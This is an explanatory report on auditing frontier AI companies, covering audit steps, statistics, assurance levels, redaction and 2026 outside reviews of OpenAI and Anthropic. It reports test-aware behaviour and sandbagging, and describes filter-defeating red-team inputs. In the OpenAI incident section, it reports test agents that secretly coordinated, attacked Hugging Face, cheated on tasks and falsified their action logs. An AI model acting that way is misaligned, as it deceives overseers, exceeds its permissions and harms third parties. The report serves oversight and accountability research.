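Software that gives an auditor only the results of a test has reached the trial stage. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, can run an auditor's test on a company's model without showing either side the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, PySyft, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials covered only small systems that were not in public use. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently.

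Other ideas remain proposals for AI audits:

- A company could give the auditor a mock model and mock data to develop tests on, then run the finished tests on the real ones.
- A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, could confirm a claim about a model or its training data.
- An AI system could summarise documents that are too sensitive for the auditor to read.
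- A restricted team could see the most sensitive material and stay out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Companies already use such "clean teams" when they negotiate mergers.

Some protections for company secrets would weaken the audit. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want secure environments to stop the company from observing the tests, since a developer that knows the tests can train its next model to pass them. Another measure would bar evaluators placed at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but because there are few specialists, it would leave fewer of them for each audit.

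Auditors can also get less access than a company has announced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In September, more than 100 researchers and other signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had called for evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of Apollo's reports should be able to learn what its staff were not allowed to see.

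## The steps of an audit

An auditor with good access can still reach a wrong conclusion by testing the wrong version of a model, accepting incomplete records or letting the company soften the report. A full audit has nine steps. Brundage and colleagues describe most of them, and outside reviews in 2026 show how some can go wrong.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement terms | A legal duty or request for an audit, the auditor's conflicts of interest | A contract covering access, time, payment and publication |
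| Scope and standard | The safety framework, relevant laws, a list of the company's models | Claims to check and criteria for judging them |
| Evidence request | Records, model versions, names of key staff | A body of evidence and a list of refusals |
| Testing | Models, safeguards, test questions, computing power | Failure rates with margins of error, and any attacks that worked |
| Inspection of security and governance | Logs, decision records, interviews | Gaps between policy and practice |
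| Factual correction | Draft findings | A corrected draft and a record of the company's objections |
| Conclusion | All the evidence | A judgement with a stated level of confidence |
| Report | The conclusion, its reasons, requests for redaction | A full version and a public version |
| Follow-up | Recommendations, later changes to the model | Confirmed repairs, and updated or withdrawn findings |

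### Terms, scope and evidence

Developers usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator and keep the terms confidential, so a company can look for an undemanding auditor. It can also ask for the right to withdraw without public disclosure. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from AI agents they used internally. Each company could withdraw without public disclosure at any time until it approved the use of its non-public information. When an audit allows this, readers cannot tell whether another company dropped out after seeing bad results.

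The scope determines which claims the auditor checks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and supply missing expertise. Confirmation alone is a weak check because an auditor who repeats a poor test will get the same unreliable result.

A company can also steer the auditor towards its best-behaved product. Heron's developer might offer its public chatbot for audit and leave out an internal version that has more permissions and fewer filters. The findings would be correct but give a false picture of the company. Testing only the separate parts of a system is a similar mistake. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope during the audit.

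The standard can also be too easy to meet. Laws generally require developers to have a safety policy but set few requirements for its contents. If Heron's developer promises only to "consider" delaying a dangerous release, an auditor who checks the company against its own policy can hardly find a breach.

The simplest way for a company to mislead auditors at the evidence stage is to leave something out. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing log entries at random instead of accepting the company's selection. They can also compare computing records with the list of models. If Heron's developer used its chips for twelve months but its disclosed models account for only nine, the auditor should ask about the other three. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company.

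### Testing by sampling and by attack

Before testing starts, the auditor should write down the questions, the measures and what will count as success. This stops either side from picking a flattering measure afterwards. The auditor must also check that the company has supplied the same model, filters and settings that the public uses.

Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test questions without the auditor's consent. Auditors can also plant distinctive text in a test set, then check whether a model has learned it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

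Even an honest test leaves uncertainty. Suppose an auditor sends Heron 1,000 requests chosen at random from ordinary use and finds no harmful answers. If Heron's true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

If the failure rate were above 0.3%, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. If people use Heron a million times a day, a rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures a day. The true number could be much lower, but the test cannot rule out 3,000. For large samples, the highest failure rate that a clean run cannot rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so an auditor would need about three million clean trials to lower the limit to one failure a day.

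This calculation assumes the graders recognise every harmful answer. If they miss one in five, the limit rises to about 0.37%, or 3,700 failures a day. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, so asking a question once reveals little about how the model usually answers it.

An auditor also learns little about attackers from random sampling, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. For example, a strange string of characters might make Heron explain how to attack a water company's computers. Ordinary users would almost never type it, so even a very large sample would probably miss it. But once someone finds the string and posts it online, anyone can use it. Auditors therefore also need to search for failures deliberately, which is called red-teaming. They reword requests, spread them over several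 messages, or use a program to look for inputs that defeat the filters. Brundage and colleagues want some of this work to be loosely structured, because standard tests can miss new kinds of failure.

Red-teaming tests whether a determined person can make the model fail. It does not estimate how often ordinary users will meet a failure, which requires sampling. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful search is harder to interpret because a more skilled team might have succeeded. The auditor should therefore report how long the team searched, what access it had and which methods it tried.

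### When the model recognises the test

Both methods become less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose Heron recognises 900 of the 1,000 requests as tests and behaves well on those because they are tests. Only the other 100 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so the upper limit rises to about 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. If Heron recognised all 1,000, the clean run would set no limit on its failure rate in real use. Auditors usually don't know how many requests the model recognised, so they can't simply correct the figure.

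A model may also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous skills, which is called sandbagging. Asking more questions of the same kind does not help, because the model can fail those too. Auditors can make tests more like real use and look for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, though neither method is certain to work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected it would be at least a few months before models could plan very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, but auditors can no longer count on that delay.

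### Security, governance and the draft

A developer may guard its public interface well but leave the weights or training systems exposed. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier AI companies that have had AI research secrets stolen. Inspectors therefore need to find out who can copy the weights, and whether staff followed the company's own rules when they approved a release.

A company can game this inspection by writing good policies that nobody follows, or by choosing which employees the auditor meets. To prevent this, the auditor can select the interviewees and compare their accounts with release checklists and logs of safety concerns. A protected whistleblower channel also lets employees report what the company has left out.

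The developer then sees the draft and can correct mistakes, for example by showing that the auditor tested an old version of a filter. But it might also use this step to argue away findings that are true but embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the developer's responses, including them in the final audit record where appropriate, and sending unresolved disputes to a process such as arbitration.

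Companies can influence a draft without asking for any changes. In its pilot, METR sent the companies a draft one week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments. It also acknowledged leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR needs good relationships with the companies to do its work, and it reported that this affected some of its judgement calls.

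### Four levels of confidence

The conclusion should state how much the auditor had to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor still assumes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, with filters on or off; a little internal information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
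| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; safety cases, decision records, samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The weights of all models, the training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
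| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident computing records, inspection of hardware and sites, and several independent teams | Nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that Heron could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release rules. Neither conclusion would rule out a secret model. A company can wrongly advertise a low-level result as a verdict on the whole business, so Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level.

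Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment. They acknowledge that some other industries would not accept such limited work as an audit. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies, which they suggest might mean those that had, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best. At this level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, and can catch careless practices and selectively reported test results. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets.

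Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at that time, but thought that with significant investment AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. At these levels, auditors need to know that nothing important is missing, but an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors would need reliable records of how the company used its computing power, and monitoring that continues after the main examination. They would also need to see the company's most sensitive material without exposing it, and the available tools do not yet work efficiently on the largest models.

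Placing auditors inside a company is one way to approach AAL-3 before the technical tools are ready. American supervisors already do this at the most important banks and at nuclear power plants. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". But ordinary employees may not know about every model or training run, so this access does not show that the auditors have seen everything.

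### What the public gets to read

Brundage and colleagues would let a company publish a summary of the full report if the auditor attests that the summary is fair. The attestation matters because a public version can mislead readers without containing a false statement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

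In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. The AI Evaluator Forum called for evaluators to have full editorial control and be free to explain where they disagreed with one another or with company staff. But in the private talks that Reuters described, Anthropic and OpenAI took a different position.

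Until at least October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), a summary of the Reuters report. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could disclose that it had made large cuts.

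Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. A company with this power can leave a conclusion in place but remove the evidence readers need to judge it.

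Anthropic wants evaluators to make up for such secrecy by publishing their own evidence and reasoning about the risks. But a later METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was redacted. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing information because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

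Secrecy is easiest to justify for details that would help someone cause harm. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold material such as dangerous biological data and ways to defeat safeguards. Commercial secrets are harder to judge because they can overlap with evidence of risk. Brundage and colleagues would send disputes over redactions to an arbitrator or standards body, so that the company would not make the final decision.

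Readers also need to know when something is missing. In its pilot, METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It removed some supporting details without telling readers where.

### Follow-up and expiry

After publication, the auditor checks whether the developer has fixed the problems. A developer can game this check by training its model to refuse the exact requests it failed on, so the auditor should test new versions of them. The auditor may also need to correct its own work. METR (2026) published the original and an updated version of its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, with an appendix explaining the differences.

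A finding applies only to the conditions the auditor examined, such as a model version, a set of safeguards and a way of offering the model. Suppose an auditor finds on March 1 that Heron's filter blocks 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks. On March 10, the company loosens the filter because it was blocking too many harmless questions. The finding about the filter no longer applies, but a finding about who can copy the weights may still hold. If the company releases a new version of Heron, the auditor needs to test its abilities and behaviour again. The auditor should also reopen the relevant findings after a serious incident, even if nothing about the model has changed, because the audit may have missed the cause.

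Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance and security once or twice a year. A training run, a release or an incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour and settings. In the Heron example, this software would detect the change to the filter on March 10 and alert the auditor, who would retest the filter without repeating the interviews. With only a yearly audit, the outdated finding could stand for almost 12 months.

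This system needs a rule for which changes trigger a review, and the field has not agreed on one. Too strict a rule would make auditors spend their time on trivial updates, while too loose a rule would let a company avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones. Monitoring is also immature. Statistical tests may detect from outside that a company has changed a model's weights, but researchers have done little work on detecting changes to its filters or standing instructions.

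### What the standards supply

No existing standard covers all nine steps. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including how it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects problems. A company can get a certificate showing that it meets them. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. Neither standard sets a maximum failure rate or specifies which dangerous abilities to test for, so a certificate would be little evidence of whether Heron could help someone attack a water company.

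ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, distinguishes four roles in an engagement: the party responsible for the subject, the party that measures it, the party that commissions the work and the practitioner who carries it out. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by the AI auditing firm BABL AI, argues that this structure suits AI but that the content is missing.

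AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is more specific to AI. Brundage and colleagues describe it as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It forbids payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. It also covers disclosure of who the evaluator is, what it examined, and any limits on its access or on what it may publish. It sets rules for how evaluators work but does not specify how safe a model must be. Bak-Coleman (2026) adds in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 cannot stop an evaluator from being lenient in the hope that the company will invite it back.

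Governments have started to work on shared testing methods. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators. The network says it aims to build internationally recognised ways to measure what advanced AI can do (NAAIMES, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan their own standards body, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. If the plan goes ahead, the companies could help write the criteria that auditors use to judge them.

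## What outside reviews of AI companies have achieved so far

Outside reviewers have begun working inside AI companies, although there is no agreed standard yet. In 2026, the evaluator METR investigated a hacking incident at OpenAI and measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. None of these reviews was a full audit, but they are the best evidence so far of what auditors can find out in practice.

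### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing site.

On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. They published the results on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth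 of free API credits for the analysis.

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what had OpenAI meant them for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason about it?
- Did they try to hide their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

In an earlier post about investigating such incidents, METR had proposed questions much like the first six, and OpenAI asked for the last one. The two agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. An audit of OpenAI would have had to cover all of these.

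The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, because OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it even to its own researchers.

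The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cyber filters OpenAI had switched off for the test. An estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

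The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, though all the false entries the investigators found were small experiments. The agents expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that cheated, but OpenAI hadn't used one.

OpenAI described the incident in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and later in a written report. In the talk, which covered a longer period than METR's review, OpenAI said that agents had used unapproved message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after July 13. METR's review covered events only up to that date, which OpenAI had chosen because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. METR's account describes the agents' reasoning and cooperation in detail, but it does not confirm OpenAI's version.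 METR did not see OpenAI's written report before publication, and checking the company's claims was outside the agreed scope.

### How complete the records were

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. These led the investigators to expand and revise their report substantially. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their report would have been much poorer, even if no one had lied to them.

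To test the larger collection, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of it. The check worked because they could compare two sets of records, although OpenAI had supplied both. They had much less evidence about the start of the period. OpenAI said it had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, and METR saw only one transcript from before then. For the rest of those days, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance that no critical steps were missing.

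Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The three reviewers had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained serious mistakes. The model missed a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart, and it reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. In another case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Using another developer's open-weight model, running on OpenAI's machines, would have reduced this conflict of interest, though that model might have made as many mistakes.

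OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the review. It limited word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning to 30. METR's private report had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained the research model. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report marked. METR also admitted that its judgement calls during editing had been affected by worry that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its findings.

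### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's work at Anthropic took longer and addressed the harder question of how much AI was speeding up AI development. If each model helps build the next one, a company may develop dangerous capabilities faster than outsiders can assess them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of METR's review of Anthropic, which ran from August 12 to October 29. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews at Anthropic. It took no payment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. According to METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, computing figures and forecasts for a future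 model. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so its evidence about them came from the company's records and staff.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) summarises the finding more broadly, describing Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

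The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

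Access to unreleased models made a clear difference to what METR could conclude. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could have seen a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which outsiders can't tell from release dates. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the inside evidence seems to have changed their minds.

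METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI was responsible.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers cannot check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks,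 which might show whether the acceleration can continue.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster, but METR did not endorse this reason. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

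Later reviews may reveal more. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of the employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Much depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories, since some of the evidence about why progress has sped up could count as model architecture.

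Without the evidence, outsiders have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Cotra, one of the investigators in the OpenAI case, did not work on the Anthropic project or see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. If AI has doubled the overall pace while computing for training has grown at its old rate, research must be producing improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally:

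rate of improvements = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If computing for experiments also stays on its earlier trend, labour must be four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of 12 in informal polls, but METR treated those as very loose evidence. The result also depends heavily on the weight given to labour relative to computing. If labour had twice as much weight, the same method would give about three to five before any adjustment for harder ideas.

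### The dispute over the threshold

METR also reviewed one section of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research.

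METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February, which it found did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic also used unpublished evidence, including its internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR stated in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material.

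As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's own scaling policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that the company had already met it.

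The two measures of speed use different baselines. Suppose a company's score rose by an average of 10 points a year before the acceleration, including 12 a year in its best sustained earlier period, and now rises by 19 a year. Progress is then 1.9 times the old average but about 1.6 times the best earlier rate. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, so this difference could matter.

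### A safeguards test before release

Testers who examine a model before release face a different problem, because the developer may still be changing it. AISI tested GPT-5.5 before release but could not properly test whether the final version of its safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own assurance that they did. The safeguards may still have worked, but AISI's other results could not establish how well the finished product would resist misuse.

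Transformer welcomes the companies' willingness to allow such tests but considers the tests of limited use when the developer doesn't have to act on the results. In that case, a tester can report that its work is incomplete but can't make the company wait for another test.

### Comparison with a full audit

| Feature of a full audit | OpenAI incident review | METR's work on Anthropic | GPT-5.5 test |
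|---|---|---|---|
| No fee from the company | Yes, but about $400,000 in API credits | Yes, but free tokens for the assessment | Yes, a government institute |
| Covers the whole company | No, seven questions about an 18-day period | No, the pace of research and related risks | No, one model |
| Outside standard that the company must meet | No | No, the review used the company's own threshold | No |
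| Tests of the systems in question | No, OpenAI had deactivated the main model | No, records and interviews only | Partly, but not the final safeguards |
| Check that the evidence is complete | Partly, by tracing 100 messages | Limited, since Anthropic could refuse requests | No, the final version remained unverified |
| Evidence that readers can examine | Partly, with limits on quotations | Little, since Anthropic removed most of the key evidence | Little on the final safeguards |
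| Follow-up on problems | No, planned repairs were outside the scope | Partly, through reviews of successive risk reports | No check of the final safeguards |
| Duty to act on the findings | No | No | No |

None of the three reviews held the company to an outside standard, covered the whole company or required it to act on the findings. METR had internal records and staff interviews, which are typical of the second AI Assurance Level, but it examined too little of either company to give that level of confidence about the whole business.

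More time would not have solved every problem. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic but could publish less of its key evidence than it did after six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose to provide better records when METR asked for them, but a less willing company could have stopped cooperating after the first two days.

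## Who may audit, and who pays them

METR charged no fee for its reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it needed each company's permission and will need it again for the next review. In most other industries, the company being audited also pays the auditor. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. This gives the auditor a reason to soften bad news, which it can do without lying, by testing a little less or accepting a weak explanation.

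Suppose Heron's developer pays an auditing firm $1 million a year, and the firm hopes to keep the contract for five years. The firm risks losing $4 million in future fees if its first-year report is harsh, but a lenient report costs it nothing unless someone discovers what the firm missed.

Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for free still face this pressure, because they want access to the company's next model. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the results.

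### Ways to limit the conflict

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The auditor states who pays it and what other ties it has, as the AEF-1 standard requires. Readers can then be more sceptical, but they cannot tell how much the ties affected the findings, and disclosure does not change the auditor's incentives.

The AI Evaluator Forum wants AI companies to use only evaluators that they don't own or govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic also says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Some industries treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. There may be too few frontier developers for that, so Brundage and colleagues suggest AI may need a higher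 limit.

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. It stops auditors from judging recent colleagues or going easy on a company that might soon hire them. But a long wait would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors, but not lead the audit.

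Rotation rules require a company to change auditors every few years. This limits how friendly the company and its auditor become, and a new auditor may find what the old one missed. But each new auditor has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and the company may still choose the replacement.

If a third party assigns the auditor, the company can no longer shop for a lenient one. A common fund, raised by a levy on all developers, can then pay the auditor a fixed fee. Ten audits at the second AI Assurance Level would cost $10 million or more a year, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions it takes to build one leading system. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money when an audit misses a danger, but they would care mostly about the losses their policies cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence about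 which works best. In January 2026, they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year.

Inspectors can check a sample of an auditor's work, and liability lets people who relied on a careless audit sue the auditor. Both discourage leniency. But the damage from an AI system could far exceed what an auditor could pay, and fear of lawsuits might lead auditors to refuse the riskiest systems, which most need an audit.

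### The Gujarat experiment

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several of these remedies together. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to renew their certification every two years, and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports.

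The safeguards did not work well. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, then about $200 to $300. Taking the measurements cost more than that, so some auditors were probably making them up.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

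- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid auditors 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these back-checks took place within 10 days of the audit visit.
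- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at plants under the old system, measuring soot and dust at the boilers. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, while the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the back-checks found only 19% in that range.

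Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that plants in the new system also polluted less. Their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one plant in ten.

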